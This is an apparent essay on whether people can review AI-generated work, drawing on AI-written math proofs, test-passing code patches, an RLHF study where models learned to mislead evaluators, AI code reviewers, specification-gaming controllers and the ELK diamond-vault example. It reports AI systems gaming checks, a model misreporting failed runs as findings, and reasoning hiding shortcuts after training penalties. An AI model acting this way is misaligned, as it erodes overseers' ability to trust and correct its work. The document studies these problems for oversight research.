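On October 6, 2026, OpenAI released 722 AI-written manuscripts on 372 open problems in seventeen branches of mathematics. They included a proof of the quasi-Riemann hypothesis, a weaker form of the Riemann hypothesis. The Straits Times' *‘Breathtaking’, ‘devastating’* (2026) reports that the proof stunned leading mathematicians. Leech and colleagues report that OpenAI said it had solved 63% of the problems in full and special cases of another 27%. OpenAI posted the manuscripts in an online repository instead of submitting them to a journal, so no editor had found referees for them first. DeMillo and Lipton object that posting a result is different from submitting it to the community that vets and absorbs new mathematics.

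OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts the next day. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) explains that a sign error had invalidated an argument in one manuscript and a construction that the other two took from it. By October 10, OpenAI had also repaired 14 other proofs. Together these are about 2% of the manuscripts, which is a minimum because few mathematicians could have read many of them closely in four days.

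A sign error makes a proof invalid, so it is not an unintended satisfaction, and Lean would have rejected the faulty step. Signal Desk's *‘Pure insanity’* (2026) reports that OpenAI had formalized 300 of the main results, about 42%, so readers had to look for invalid steps in the others themselves. For the formalized results, readers had to check whether the Lean files included the paper's main theorem, since some omit it.

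Reactions that mathematicians published that week suggest that some of the proofs were readable, at least to readers with the right background. In Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), Roman Sauer describes a favorite trick of replacing a manifold, a kind of curved space, with an object from ergodic theory. Within about two days of the release, he had recognized the trick, and two papers based on it, in OpenAI's solutions to two seemingly unrelated problems. Someone who already knew the trick could quickly see how each proof worked, but other readers would have had to learn it first, and specialists in either problem might not have known where to look for it.

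Most of the results had no such reader yet. In *The Mathocalypse* (2026), the computer scientist Scott Aaronson predicts that mathematicians will be able to do all sorts of new things with the ideas in the 372 solutions "if and when" they understand them. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* promises to improve the exposition in future releases and to fund workshops on understanding major AI results. The October manuscripts may therefore be difficult partly because little effort went into presenting them.

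Nobody seems to have published figures for how long experts took to review individual manuscripts. According to the Signal Desk headline, mathematicians will need years to make sense of the release, but this is not a measurement, and it includes understanding the results as well as checking them. The claim is plausible. If each of the 372 solutions took an expert one 40-hour week, the total would be 14,880 hours, or more than seven years of full-time work for one person. Many people could share the work, but only a few are qualified to review any one result.

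The cost of finding the solutions is better documented. The average result used as much computing as about three hours of ChatGPT Pro, which Leech and colleagues very roughly value at $100 to $1,000. The model attempted about 4,000 problems to get 372 results, or about 11 attempts per result. If failed attempts cost as much as successful ones, each result cost between $1,100 and $11,000. Paying an expert to review a manuscript for a few weeks could easily cost more than that. The cheap-review defense depends on reviewing a solution costing far less than finding it, but for some of these results reviewing may already cost more.

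This reversal depends as much on how much effort the search takes as on how strong the optimizer is. A human mathematician might have spent years finding the same proof, and a referee's few weeks would then have seemed short.

### A human proof that referees could not certify

Mathematicians had trouble reviewing long proofs well before AI systems wrote any. In 1998 Thomas Hales, with help from Samuel Ferguson, completed a proof of the Kepler conjecture on the densest packing of equal spheres. The proof consisted of about 250 pages of text and 3 gigabytes of computer programs, data and results. The *Annals of Mathematics* assigned twelve referees. After about four years, their leader, Gábor Fejes Tóth, reported that they were 99% certain the proof was correct but could not certify all the computer calculations. The editor told Hales that the referees had run out of energy. The journal still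 published the proof in 2005.

Hales had meanwhile started Flyspeck to produce a proof that a machine could check, and the project finished in 2014. During this work, Hales and colleagues reorganized the original argument and published a list of corrections in 2010. Even an exceptional review had therefore missed some mistakes, though they were fixable.

The proof of the Kepler conjecture makes it harder to blame AI for proofs that take too much work to review. People designed the argument and wanted others to follow it, but it still needed more checking than twelve experts could do. However, mathematicians with computers are a stronger optimizer than mathematicians without them. Kepler stated the conjecture in 1611, and nobody proved it until computers could handle the huge number of cases. The proof is thus an example of stronger search solving a hard problem in a way that people can barely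 review.

The difficulty of reviewing a proof also depends heavily on the particular problem. Viazovska's 2016 proof of the sphere packing theorem in eight dimensions takes about 25 pages and needs no computation comparable to the one in Hales's proof for three dimensions, although the higher dimension might suggest a longer proof.

### Looking for a hidden unintended satisfaction

The evidence so far concerns reading time, but the argument for output review is that it catches solutions nobody wanted. A clear failure of review would be a valid formal proof of a statement that doesn't match what people meant, where readers missed the mismatch because the proof was long or difficult. There seems to be no documented case of this.

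Flyspeck's swapped quantifiers are the closest example of a long proof hiding a gap, but they are better evidence that people misread specifications. Although the published criticism dates from three years after the project finished, a careful reader could have found the problem without opening the proof.

Other failures from 2026 don't fit the description either. The bogus proofs of Fermat's Last Theorem and of the negation of the Collatz conjecture relied on software bugs, not flawed statements. Bastounis and colleagues found mismatches between two versions of an argument in OpenAI's work on the Navier–Stokes equations. In one mismatch that Aryal cites, the paper requires four additional derivatives, while the corresponding Lean result uses five.

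The lack of a documented case is only weak evidence that such cases are rare. To discover that a long proof exploits its formal statement, people have to audit the statement, and they have done so thoroughly for only a few of the largest proofs. Even if 26% of all such proofs satisfied their statements in unintended ways, an audit of ten chosen at random would have about a 5% chance of finding no such case (0.74¹⁰ ≈ 0.05). The actual sample is smaller and far from random. It includes the formal statements of Fermat's Last Theorem and the Riemann hypothesis, which experts had vetted in advance. A hidden gap is more likely in a result that few people care about and that depends on new definitions.

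Such gaps could be harder to find if people lose insight into the mathematics. In *The technical debt of AI-generated mathematics*, Cohn (2026) argues that people who lack crucial understanding can't work out what they need to know. Cohn, who helped prove the 24-dimensional sphere-packing theorem, was writing about the value of mathematics rather than specifications, but the point also applies to anyone deciding which cases a formal statement should cover.

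## Evidence from code

Programmers usually test their code on examples and rarely prove it correct, so a program can pass every test and still do something nobody wanted. Researchers can therefore study how often people reject code that passes its tests and how often they accept code that is wrong.

### Patches that pass the tests but not the maintainers

SWE-bench Verified is a benchmark of 500 real problems from 12 open-source projects. For each problem, an AI system proposes a patch (a change to the project's code) and succeeds if the changed code passes a set of tests. For *Many SWE-bench Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, asked four maintainers of three such projects whether they would accept 296 AI patches, most of which had passed the tests. The maintainers did not know whether a person or an AI system had written each patch.

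The maintainers rejected about half of the test-passing patches, even after METR adjusted for inconsistency in their decisions. The maintainers also reviewed 47 human-written patches that the projects had previously accepted, and they accepted only 68% of those. METR scored models relative to that rate, so a model with 34% of its patches accepted would score 50%.

Some of the rejected patches were unintended satisfactions, which left the reported problem unsolved or broke other code. Others worked but were verbose or ignored the project's conventions. The mix changed as models improved. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed the tests more often than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but maintainers also found more of its patches that passed the tests but didn't work. More of Claude 4 Opus's failures were only in code quality, which is mainly what Claude 4.5 Sonnet improved. This is mild evidence against the prediction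 that stronger optimizers exploit deeper gaps, though maintainers could report only the failures they noticed.

The gap between the tests and the maintainers' decisions seemed to widen by 9.6 percentage points a year, but this trend is fragile. Among models that were the best available at release, the estimate was 4.1 points a year, with a standard error of 12.1. The newest model in the study dates from 2025, and each model had one attempt at each problem and could not respond to comments. The human patches changed only about 17 lines on average, so reviewers can disagree about even very short changes.

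### Training a model to pass simple tests

METR could not calculate a miss rate because nobody knew which accepted patches were faulty. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) could calculate one in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* because their programming problems came with an average of 34 tests each. They counted a program as correct if it passed all of its tests.

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model to produce outputs that people rate highly. Wen and colleagues had too few human ratings of programs to do this directly, so they first watched how people judged programs and found that evaluators typically wrote two or three simple tests. They then took a model with 7 billion parameters that had learned to imitate correct solutions, and rewarded it whenever its program passed the two easiest tests for the problem.

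Ten students with Python experience judged programs the model wrote before and after the training, without knowing which version each came from. They had ten minutes for each program and could run it on their own tests.

| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong programs that evaluators accepted | 29.6% | 47.9% |
| All judgments that were mistaken | 31.3% | 45.7% |
| Average time per program | 540 seconds | 558 seconds |

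The evaluators' approval rate rose by 14.3 percentage points after the training, although the programs were correct barely more often. The first row covers only problems that both versions got wrong, so the rise doesn't come from a change in which problems the model failed.

The trained model's wrong programs had fewer helper functions and more complicated control flow than the untrained model's. Evaluators who couldn't follow the logic relied on testing instead. They wrote three to five tests, and some of the trained model's wrong programs passed all of them, while the untrained model's typically failed the first test. In one example, the trained model's program passed every test the evaluator wrote but only 26.8% of the hidden ones. The untrained model's program for the same problem passed 58.3% of the hidden tests, but its mistake was easy to find because the code was divided into clear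 parts.

The two easy tests were in effect an incomplete specification, and training made the model better at satisfying it without improving its programming. When Wen and colleagues instead rewarded the model for passing the full set of tests, more of its programs were correct, and the wrong ones misled people far less often. This suggests that the incomplete specification caused more of the problem than the training did.

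Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, dispute the results. They mainly criticize a second experiment, in which a model answered questions about long stories. The software cut the stories off so early that 86–88% of the examples lacked the information needed to answer correctly, and the system that assigned rewards did not receive the stories. After Chandna and colleagues fixed these problems and switched to a newer model, training raised accuracy from 49% to 72%, while the original training had left it near 50%. They did not repeat either experiment with human evaluators.

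The programming experiment had a milder version of the same fault. The software truncated about a third of the problem descriptions and limited programs to 384 tokens, which may have encouraged dense code. In *Do Language Models Really Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF?*, the critics write that they would be somewhat surprised if this explained most of the effect on programming. In a reply included there, the original researchers say such truncation is common in widely used training software and stand by their claim.

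The cuts weaken the conclusion that ordinary training teaches models to mislead people. They matter less for how hard the code is to review, because evaluators missed more wrong programs regardless of why the code was dense. But the evidence comes from ten students and a small, old model, and the increase in the students' error rates was barely statistically significant (p = 0.049).

### AI reviewers that reject too much

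An AI system can read code far faster than a person, so one response to a growing number of changes is to have it review them first. *RTLReviewBench* (Mahmud, 2026) tested 12 language models as reviewers of hardware designs written in Verilog, a language for describing circuits. For each of 114 designs, the benchmark has a written specification, a correct module and a faulty one. The reviewer sees the specification and one of the modules, and must judge without running the module whether it meets the specification.

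Eleven of the 12 models missed at most 3.5% of the faulty modules. Llama 3.3 70B missed 26.3% and accounted for about half of all the misses in the study. The models differed much more in how often they rejected correct modules, with rates from 2% to 59%. Some misapplied the rules of Verilog, and others added requirements that weren't in the specification.

Half of the modules in the benchmark are faulty. In practice far fewer are likely to be, and false alarms then matter much more. Suppose a reviewer with the same error rates reads 1,000 changes, 20 of them faulty:

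| Reviewer | Faulty modules missed | Correct modules rejected | Changes rejected out of 1,000 | Rejections that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 5.5 (thinking) | 2.6% | 1.8% | About 40 | 53% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.9% | 5.3% | About 70 | 28% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0% | 13.2% | About 150 | 13% |
| GPT-5.4 | 3.5% | 28.9% | About 300 | 6% |
| GPT-4.1 | 1.8% | 58.8% | About 600 | 3% |

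A person using the first reviewer could check about 40 of the 1,000 changes and expect to find 19 or 20 of the 20 faults, which would be a strong argument that review can stay manageable. With GPT-4.1, the person would have to read about 600 changes and would probably soon start ignoring the warnings.

Some false alarms are easy to prevent by changing the prompt. Mahmud's standard format asked for a verdict first and an explanation second. In that format, Gemma 4 called one module correct and then explained that the module was buggy and computed the wrong function. Asking for the reasoning first, and telling the model to trace the circuit step by step, raised GPT-4.1's accuracy from 70% to 86%. The accuracy of the best models, which already reasoned at length, changed little.

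The low miss rates may not hold against a strong optimizer. Most of the faulty modules came from Qwen2.5-Coder models, which are much weaker than the best reviewers, so the results mostly reflect strong overseers reviewing the work of weak optimizers. The faults also violated a written specification that the reviewer could see. Comparing the code with that specification would not reveal a fault if the relevant requirement were missing from it.

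Mahmud also found that realistic faults are harder to catch. On the same 42 designs, the models missed 28 of 504 real faults from AI-written code (5.6%) and 9 of 504 faults made by changing a single operator in correct code (1.8%). AI-written faults sit in code that looks right as a whole, so they don't stand out the way a misplaced operator can.

The reviewers also exposed mistakes in the benchmark. Before Mahmud cleaned the data, half of the apparent misses came from six modules that were labeled faulty but worked correctly. They had failed their tests only because of quirks in the simulator. All 12 reviewers misjudged one module, whose specification did not match its reference design. Reading code can therefore reveal that the check or the specification is wrong.

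### Grading work that takes hours or days

The programs in these studies were short, but AI systems now complete much longer tasks. METR rates a task's difficulty by how long people take to finish it. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that the length of task the best models can complete had been doubling every four months, and that METR has since added tasks expected to take people far longer than the earlier ones. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) concludes that the models' abilities are also becoming harder to measure.

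Longer tasks are harder to grade. METR's scale depends on how long tasks take people, so timing one person on a 40-hour task would take a full working week. Many long tasks also have no answer that a machine can check. Newsroom America gives the example of choosing a new research direction, where success is hard to define and slow to confirm.

Someone with the right expertise has to read the results of such work. In one METR task, models designed new tests of AI systems, and METR's researchers scored the designs and judged none of them useful. Using AI systems as graders would save time, but in another task models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

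The research group Epoch AI tried to automate its own work, which includes coding, data analysis and graphic design. It graded AI systems against the standards it applies to its staff. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that this took more work than most standard benchmarks. The best models met 65% of the criteria on average, so a person still had to find and fix the remaining mistakes.

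GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other AI models but allowed them too few tokens, so 22% of the runs could not return an answer. It then reported these failures as a key finding about what the models could do. Someone who read only the write-up would see an interesting result. Finding the mistake would take more time, because they would have to check the settings and judge whether the token limit was high enough.

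Good benchmark results can't replace this work, since benchmarks tend to use tasks that are easy to grade. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports a later test of six models on Epoch's tasks. None met the standard for employees, not even the two that top Epoch's index of AI capabilities.

Grading can become less demanding. Hong and colleagues dropped a simple chart-making task from their evaluation because Claude Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on its first try, and Epoch now partly automates that work. People tend to stop checking a system closely once it is usually right, which saves time but makes them less likely to notice the occasional failure.

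### More changes and rarer faults

Review can get worse even if each piece of code stays as readable as before. One reason is that there can be more code to review. *Flow-by-Flow* (Naito, 2026) describes the load on reviewers as the number of outputs multiplied by the time needed to review each one properly. If this exceeds the time reviewers have, they must leave some outputs unread or read them all less carefully. Naito cites evidence from patent offices, where examiners who had fewer hours per application after a promotion searched less, granted more patents and granted weaker ones.

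In Naito's model, if the load grows by 30% a year, doubling the number of reviewers postpones the overload by only 2.6 years, since 1.3²·⁶ ≈ 2. Cutting the load by 95%, for example with much better tools, postpones it by 11.4 years. Naito did not calibrate the model on real institutions, and it applies to places where anyone can submit work and no machine can check whether it is right. Open-source projects come close to this, since tests check only part of what maintainers need to know. The model fits companies less well, because a company can limit how many changes its own AI systems submit.

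The second reason is that people tend to miss rare faults. Naito notes, citing earlier research, that reviewers check less when errors are rare and miss a disproportionate share of them. Part of this is inattention, but even an attentive reviewer has a reason to become more lenient as faults become rarer. Suppose the reviewer rejects a change only when signs of trouble make it more likely than not that the change was unintended. When 2% of changes are unintended, the odds start at 1 to 49, so the signs must be more than 49 times as likely in an unintended change as in a good one. When 1% are unintended, they must be more than 99 times as likely. A detail suspicious enough to justify rejection at 2% may therefore not be enough at 1%.

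An example with invented numbers shows how volume and rarity combine. A weaker AI system submits 1,000 changes, and a stronger one later submits 3,000 in the same time. The stronger system's changes are less often unintended, but reviewers catch a smaller share of those that are:

| | Weaker system | Stronger system |
|---|---|---|
| Changes | 1,000 | 3,000 |
| Unintended changes | 20 (2%) | 30 (1%) |
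| Share that reviewers catch | 70% | 40% |
| Unintended changes caught | 14 | 12 |
| Unintended changes that pass | 6 | 18 |

Three times as many unintended changes get through, even though the stronger system is twice as reliable. If reviewers still caught 70%, nine would get through instead of 18, so the lower catch rate accounts for most of the increase. The team might not notice, because it sees only the unintended changes it catches, and those fell from 14 to 12, which looks like a small improvement.

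One way to get back to six missed changes is to have several people read every change and to reject it if any of them objects. If each reader independently misses 60% of the 30 unintended changes, k readers will all miss 30 × 0.6ᵏ of them on average. That is 6.5 for three readers, which is slightly too many, and 3.9 for four. Having four people read all 3,000 changes takes 12,000 readings, twelve times the 1,000 needed for the weaker system, although there are only three times as many changes.

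More readers also reject more good changes. If each reading wrongly rejects 2% of good changes, the team rejects about 20 from the weaker system and about 230 from the stronger one, and someone has to sort these out.

The example depends heavily on the catch rates. Students in the experiment by Wen and colleagues caught about 70% of wrong programs before the model's training and about 52% afterwards. If reviewers caught 52% instead of 40%, about 14 unintended changes would pass, and three readings of each change, or 9,000 in all, would be enough. But most programs in that experiment were probably wrong, and the items in *RTLReviewBench* and the prover–verifier games were evenly split between faulty and correct, so none of these experiments shows how well people catch a fault that appears once in a hundred changes.

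### Reviewers who miss the same faults

Four readings are enough only if the readers make unrelated mistakes, and Wen and colleagues' figures suggest that people's mistakes are related. Two evaluators' verdicts on the same program correlated at 0.63, while an evaluator's verdict correlated with the truth at only 0.49. If the verdicts had only the truth in common, they would correlate with each other at about 0.49 × 0.49 = 0.24. The evaluators probably also share habits, such as trying the same simple inputs.

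After removing the part that the truth explains, the remaining correlation is about (0.63 − 0.24)/(1 − 0.24) ≈ 0.5. If, as a rough guide, two readers' misses in the example have this correlation, the chance that both miss a given unintended change is 0.6² + 0.5 × 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.48. Adding a second reader would then reduce the number of unintended changes that pass from 18 to about 14, compared with about 11 if their misses were independent.

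With more readers, the faults that nobody can see set a limit. Suppose that some share of the unintended changes would fool every reader, and that readers' mistakes on the others are independent. Each reader still misses 60% overall:

| Share that fools every reader | Changes that pass after four readings | Readings of each change needed to get down to six |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 3.9 | 4 |
| 10% | 5.6 | 4 |
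| 15% | 6.5 | 5 |
| 20% | 7.5 | No number is enough |
| 25% | 8.6 | No number is enough |

A small blind spot shared by all readers makes little difference, but once it covers a fifth of the 30 unintended changes, adding readers of the same kind can't solve the problem. A single reader's miss rate is 60% in every row, so the team could not work out which row it was in by measuring that rate.

Repeated readings by one AI model seem to add almost nothing. Mahmud had each of three models judge every module five times. All five verdicts agreed on 93–94% of the modules, and taking the majority verdict left accuracy the same or slightly lower. Combining models from different companies worked better than repeating one model, but a majority vote of three was no more accurate than the best single reviewer unless Mahmud chose the three with hindsight. These results don't rule out that a varied group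 could catch more faults, with more false alarms, if one objection were enough to reject a change.

The reviewer may also share blind spots with the system that wrote the code. If a model misses a requirement when writing a program, another copy of the model may not notice the omission when reviewing the program.

Optimization can make reviewers' shared blind spots matter more. When training rewards code that gets past reviewers, the faults they catch become less common, and a growing share of the remaining faults are ones they all miss. Wen and colleagues' model never saw the students' tests, but it had trained on tests chosen to resemble them. A second student would probably have written similar tests.

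## Evidence from plans and strategies

Whether a plan works depends on the world as well as on what the plan says, whereas Lean can check a proof from its text alone and a program's output follows from its code and input. A plan to deliver medicine by noon fails if a bridge has collapsed, and nobody can discover that by reading the plan. A machine can check a plan only against a world model, so if the model is wrong, the check can be wrong too.

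Plans and strategies weaken the premise that gaps in a specification show up in solutions. A proof that exploits a gap contains the exploit somewhere in its text, but a plan can consist entirely of ordinary-looking steps that together have an unwanted effect, which a reviewer has to work out. Many plans must also allow for what other people or the weather will do. A strategy gives a response to every situation that can arise, so it can be enormous even when the goal is simple.

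### Perfect chess that experts cannot explain

Chess is an easy case in one respect, because its rules are a complete and exact world model. The goal, to force checkmate, can be stated in one line. For every position with a small number of pieces, an endgame tablebase records whether perfect play leads to a win, a loss or a draw. Many tablebases also record how many moves a win takes.

Programs build a tablebase backwards. They start from the positions in which Black is checkmated, then find those in which White can give mate at once, then those in which every Black move leads to one of these, and so on until no new positions turn up. Let D(p) be the number of moves White needs to force mate from position p, with White to move. If White can mate at once, D(p) = 1. Otherwise

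D(p) = 1 + min over White's moves m of (max over Black's replies r of D(p after m and r)),

leaving out moves that stalemate Black, and D(p) is infinite if White cannot force mate. A second program can confirm a finished table by testing this equation at every position, so nobody has to understand any of the wins.

Nobody could read all of the chess endgame tables for seven pieces. They cover about 424 trillion positions, and looking at one a second without a break would take about 13 million years. The longest forced mate takes 549 moves. In another position, where mate takes 200 moves, White leaves the pawn alone until move 119. Even grandmasters often can't say why a particular move in such a win is right. The move may matter only because of something that becomes possible a hundred moves later, and the table gives only a single number for it.

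Human theory was sometimes wrong about these endings. In 1851 Bernhard Horwitz and Josef Kling proposed that a lone knight could hold a draw against two bishops from a well-chosen defensive position. Tablebases showed that the bishops generally win, in at most 78 moves. A reviewer who relied on the theory would have thought the winning plan pointless. Experts have since come to understand these endings somewhat better, and the grandmaster John Nunn wrote three books based on tablebase analysis.

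Some tablebases also contain solutions that meet their specification but not its intent. These tablebases ignore the fifty-move rule, which lets a player claim a draw after fifty moves without a capture or a pawn move, so they include forced wins that an opponent could turn into draws. Chess players call these cursed wins. Every move in one is perfect by the table's specification. A reviewer who understood none of the moves could still find the problem by counting them, but only if they thought of the rule.

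The same moves can be what people want under other rules. Since 2014 the International Correspondence Chess Federation has let players claim a win from a tablebase, and it doesn't apply the fifty-move rule to such claims. Whether a cursed win is a mistake therefore depends on the rules and can't be determined from the moves alone. The federation also accepts these wins without asking anyone to explain them.

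Errors in a world model can also hide good solutions. Chess tablebases leave out castling, so for one composed puzzle the table gives a 33-move win instead of the composer's quick mate by castling.

### Teaching AlphaZero's concepts to grandmasters

AlphaZero, a Google DeepMind program that learned chess by playing against itself, plays far better than any person. In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (2023), Schut, Tomašev and colleagues tested whether grandmasters could learn some of what AlphaZero had discovered.

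AlphaZero's neural network represents each position as a long list of numbers. The researchers compared the line of play that AlphaZero preferred with worse lines from its search. They then looked for candidate concepts, each a vector v that scored the preferred positions at least as high as the worse ones, so that v·z⁺ ≥ v·z⁻, where z⁺ and z⁻ are the network's representations of the better and worse positions.

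Because a candidate concept might be meaningless or too obscure for anyone to learn, the researchers trained a weaker version of AlphaZero on examples of each one, and kept the concept only if the weaker version then did better on new examples. This test eliminated 97.6% of the candidates. Many of these were probably noise, but the test would also eliminate a deep idea that the weaker version couldn't learn. The experiment with people therefore provides little evidence about the ideas that are hardest to teach.

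Four grandmasters each worked through 36 to 48 puzzles in three phases. They solved some unaided, studied others alongside AlphaZero's solutions, and then solved new ones. Their scores rose by 42, 25, 16 and 6 percentage points from the first phase to the last. The teaching failed for one of the concepts.

These numbers are small. If the puzzles were split evenly, each phase had 12 to 16 of them, so the largest gain was about five puzzles and the smallest was one. If the teaching did nothing and each score was equally likely to rise or fall, all four would still rise one time in sixteen. There was also no comparison group, so practice may explain part of the improvement.

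Still, the study is encouraging because it suggests that people can learn ideas from a system much stronger than they are. But it relied on students who were among the best players in the world, and it showed them only the small share of concepts that had passed the filter. It also scored them on agreement with AlphaZero, so it did not test whether they could notice when a move was wrong, as reviewers must. Researchers could test this by mixing flawed moves into the puzzles and measuring how many the grandmasters accepted before and after the teaching.

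There is some evidence that human concepts describe only part of how chess programs choose moves. In *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025) studied a network that plays at grandmaster level. Its early layers encoded concepts such as control of the center with up to 85% accuracy, but accuracy fell to 50–65% in deeper layers, which are closer to the final choice of move. The deeper layers may use ideas that people have no words for, or they may just discard facts that are no longer needed once the network has begun to settle on a move.

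### Controllers that keep the environment from cooperating

A controller decides what a machine does in response to its environment. In reactive synthesis, a program builds a controller from a specification in temporal logic, a formal language for describing what happens over time. A controller usually can't succeed under all conditions, so engineers also state what they assume about the environment. *Environmentally-friendly GR(1) Synthesis* (2019) gives the usual form of the specification as A ⇒ G, which means that if the environment satisfies the assumptions A, the system satisfies the guarantees G.

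This form has a loophole because an implication is true whenever its first part is false. A controller can therefore satisfy the specification by making the environment break the assumptions.

Suppose a robot has to take parcels into a room, and a person opens the door from time to time. The door can't open while the robot is leaning against it. The specification is

□◇(the door is open) ⇒ □◇(the robot delivers a parcel),

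where □ means "always" and ◇ means "eventually", so □◇ means "again and again, forever".

| What the robot does | The door keeps opening | Parcels keep arriving | Specification |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waits beside the door and delivers when it opens | Yes | Yes | Satisfied |
| Waits beside the door and never goes in | Yes | No | Violated |
| Leans against the door forever | No | No | Satisfied |

Anyone watching would notice the robot blocking the door. But a controller with millions of states might block it only when several unusual conditions coincide, and a reviewer could easily miss that.

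The loophole exists in GR(1), a restricted kind of temporal logic that engineers use because synthesis is much faster than in full temporal logic. *Automated Synthesis of Controllers for Search and Rescue from Temporal Logic Specifications* (2013) notes that a GR(1) formula places no restrictions on the controller once the environment violates the formula's assumptions.

An obvious repair is to replace A ⇒ G with "A and G", so that the controller has to bring about both. But then no controller can succeed, because the person may simply leave the door shut. A workable repair has to distinguish an environment that fails on its own from one that the system has obstructed. *How to Handle Assumptions in Synthesis* (2014) compares several approaches, including these:

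- The system must keep its safety guarantees at least until the environment breaks a safety assumption, where "safety" means that some bad event never happens. This stops a robot from crushing parcels today because it can force a violation tomorrow. It doesn't stop the robot from leaning against the door, which breaks no safety rule.
- The system must never prevent the environment from fulfilling its assumptions. This does rule out leaning against the door forever.

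*Environmentally-friendly GR(1) Synthesis* builds a similar condition into the synthesis problem by assuming that the environment will satisfy the assumptions made about it unless the system prevents it from doing so.

The repaired specification can still have a gap. A robot could lean against the door all day but roll aside for one second at midnight. If the world model lets the person open the door at any moment, the robot meets the specification, because the door can still be opened again and again. But the model is wrong about how quickly people can act. In practice nobody will open the door in that second, so no parcels will arrive. This exploit is harder to spot than the original one, because the robot does move and clear the doorway.

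Engineers can create a similar problem without an optimizer. When no controller can satisfy a specification, they often add assumptions until one can. *Learning to adapt GR(1) specifications through degradation* (2026) warns that they may choose these assumptions to make a controller possible rather than to describe the real environment. For example, an engineer could assume that nobody ever stands in the corridor. The synthesized controller would then be provably correct but of little use in a real building.

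### Controllers small enough to read

Synthesis programs often produce a controller as a lookup table that lists the permitted actions in every state. *dtControl* (Ashok, Jackermeier and colleagues, 2020) describes a tool that turns these tables into decision trees, which choose an action through a series of tests on the state.

If all the states share the same set of permitted actions, the tree is a single leaf with those actions. Otherwise the tool chooses a question, such as whether the speed is below 20, divides the states by the answer, and repeats the process on each group. Finding the smallest tree is NP-complete, so the tool chooses questions by rules of thumb. A poor choice makes the tree larger but not wrong. The trees reproduce the controller exactly or keep a safe subset of its permitted actions. *dtControl 2.0* (2021) emphasizes that, unlike most decision trees in machine learning,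 they do not generalize from examples.

A decision tree can be much smaller if it keeps only some of the permitted actions. Suppose a cruise controller may slow down at any distance from the car ahead, hold its speed at 40 meters or more, and speed up at 80 meters or more. A tree that records every permitted action needs two questions. But if the tool may pick one permitted action for each state, it can pick "slow down" every time, and the tree needs no questions. The car will then stop and stay there, which satisfies a specification that only prohibits collisions.

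Anyone who reads that tree will see that the specification doesn't require progress. If a car stalled only at certain combinations of speed, distance and slope, the fault would be hard to find in a huge table but would appear as a branch in a small tree. For some controllers, a stronger search for simple forms can make the output easier to review and help people find gaps in the specification.

Ashok and colleagues produced trees with fewer than ten decision nodes in five of their ten case studies. All ten controllers were memoryless, meaning the action depends only on the current state. The tool can't make a simple tree from a controller that has no simple pattern. A tree shows what a controller does but not why it works, so a reader still relies on the machine's proof and the world model behind it.

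Chess seems much less compressible. Programmers reduced the seven-piece tablebases from 140 terabytes to 18.4, partly by storing different information about each win, but that is still too much for anyone to read.

### The diamond in the vault

In chess and controller synthesis, people write down the world model. An AI system that plans in the real world may instead use a learned model that no person can read. Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021), in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, illustrate this difficulty with an imaginary vault that protects a diamond. The vault has cameras and many machines that can lock doors, move objects and stop thieves.

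*Some Hacky ELK Ideas* describes two AI systems that control machines guarding a diamond. A predictor takes the current video and a plan for the machines, and predicts the future video. A planner searches for plans after which the predicted video still shows the diamond. One such plan stops the thief, while another lets the thief take the diamond and puts a screen with a picture of it in front of the camera.

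The formal specification requires the final video to show a diamond, while the intended one requires the diamond to be in the vault. The predictor may be completely accurate, because the video really will show a diamond. Reading the plan may not help either, since it could be thousands of motor commands whose combined effect no person can work out. If people wait to see what happens, the camera will show a diamond even if the real one is gone.

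An example with invented numbers shows why stronger planners make this worse. Suppose the planner tries plans at random and returns the first that keeps a diamond on the video. One plan in a million fakes the picture. Against an ordinary burglar, one plan in a hundred protects the diamond, so only about one returned plan in 10,000 is a fake. Against an expert thief, only one plan in ten million protects it:

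| | Weak planner | Strong planner |
|---|---|---|
| Plans tried | 10,000 | 10,000,000 |
| Chance of returning a plan against the expert thief | About 1% | Over 99.9% |
| Share of returned plans that are fakes | 91% | 91% |

Most of the plans either planner returned would be fakes, but the weak one almost always returns nothing, so its owners know the vault isn't safe. The strong one nearly always returns a plan that looks successful. More cameras would make faking rarer, but an even stronger planner could search for ways to fool all of them at once.

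Christiano and colleagues look for a way to use what the predictor has learned. To predict the video correctly, the predictor may have to represent that a screen will cover the camera. If people could train a third system, a reporter, to read this information from the predictor's internal numbers, they could ask the reporter whether the diamond was still there.

The reporter is hard to train because people can supply correct answers only for cases they can judge themselves. In those cases, a reporter that honestly translates the predictor's knowledge gives the same answers as one that works out what a person watching the video would believe, so training rewards both equally. Their answers differ only when the video misleads people, and no training answers exist for those cases. A debate between AI systems helps only if the critic has information about the screen and can show the judge evidence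 other than the video.

Reviewers could also read what a planner writes while it reasons, but training can make that record less informative. Dragan and Popa (2026) report in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* that when a Google training run accidentally penalized shortcuts in a model's written reasoning, the model openly discussed them 61% less often. This drop did not show that the model took fewer shortcuts.

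## What a specification audit costs and how reliable it is

Auditing specifications instead of solutions works well if specifications are short and people judge them correctly. The Riemann hypothesis was an easy case, since its formal statement is one sentence built from definitions that experts had already vetted. On Xena, Buzzard describes two harder cases from November 2026.

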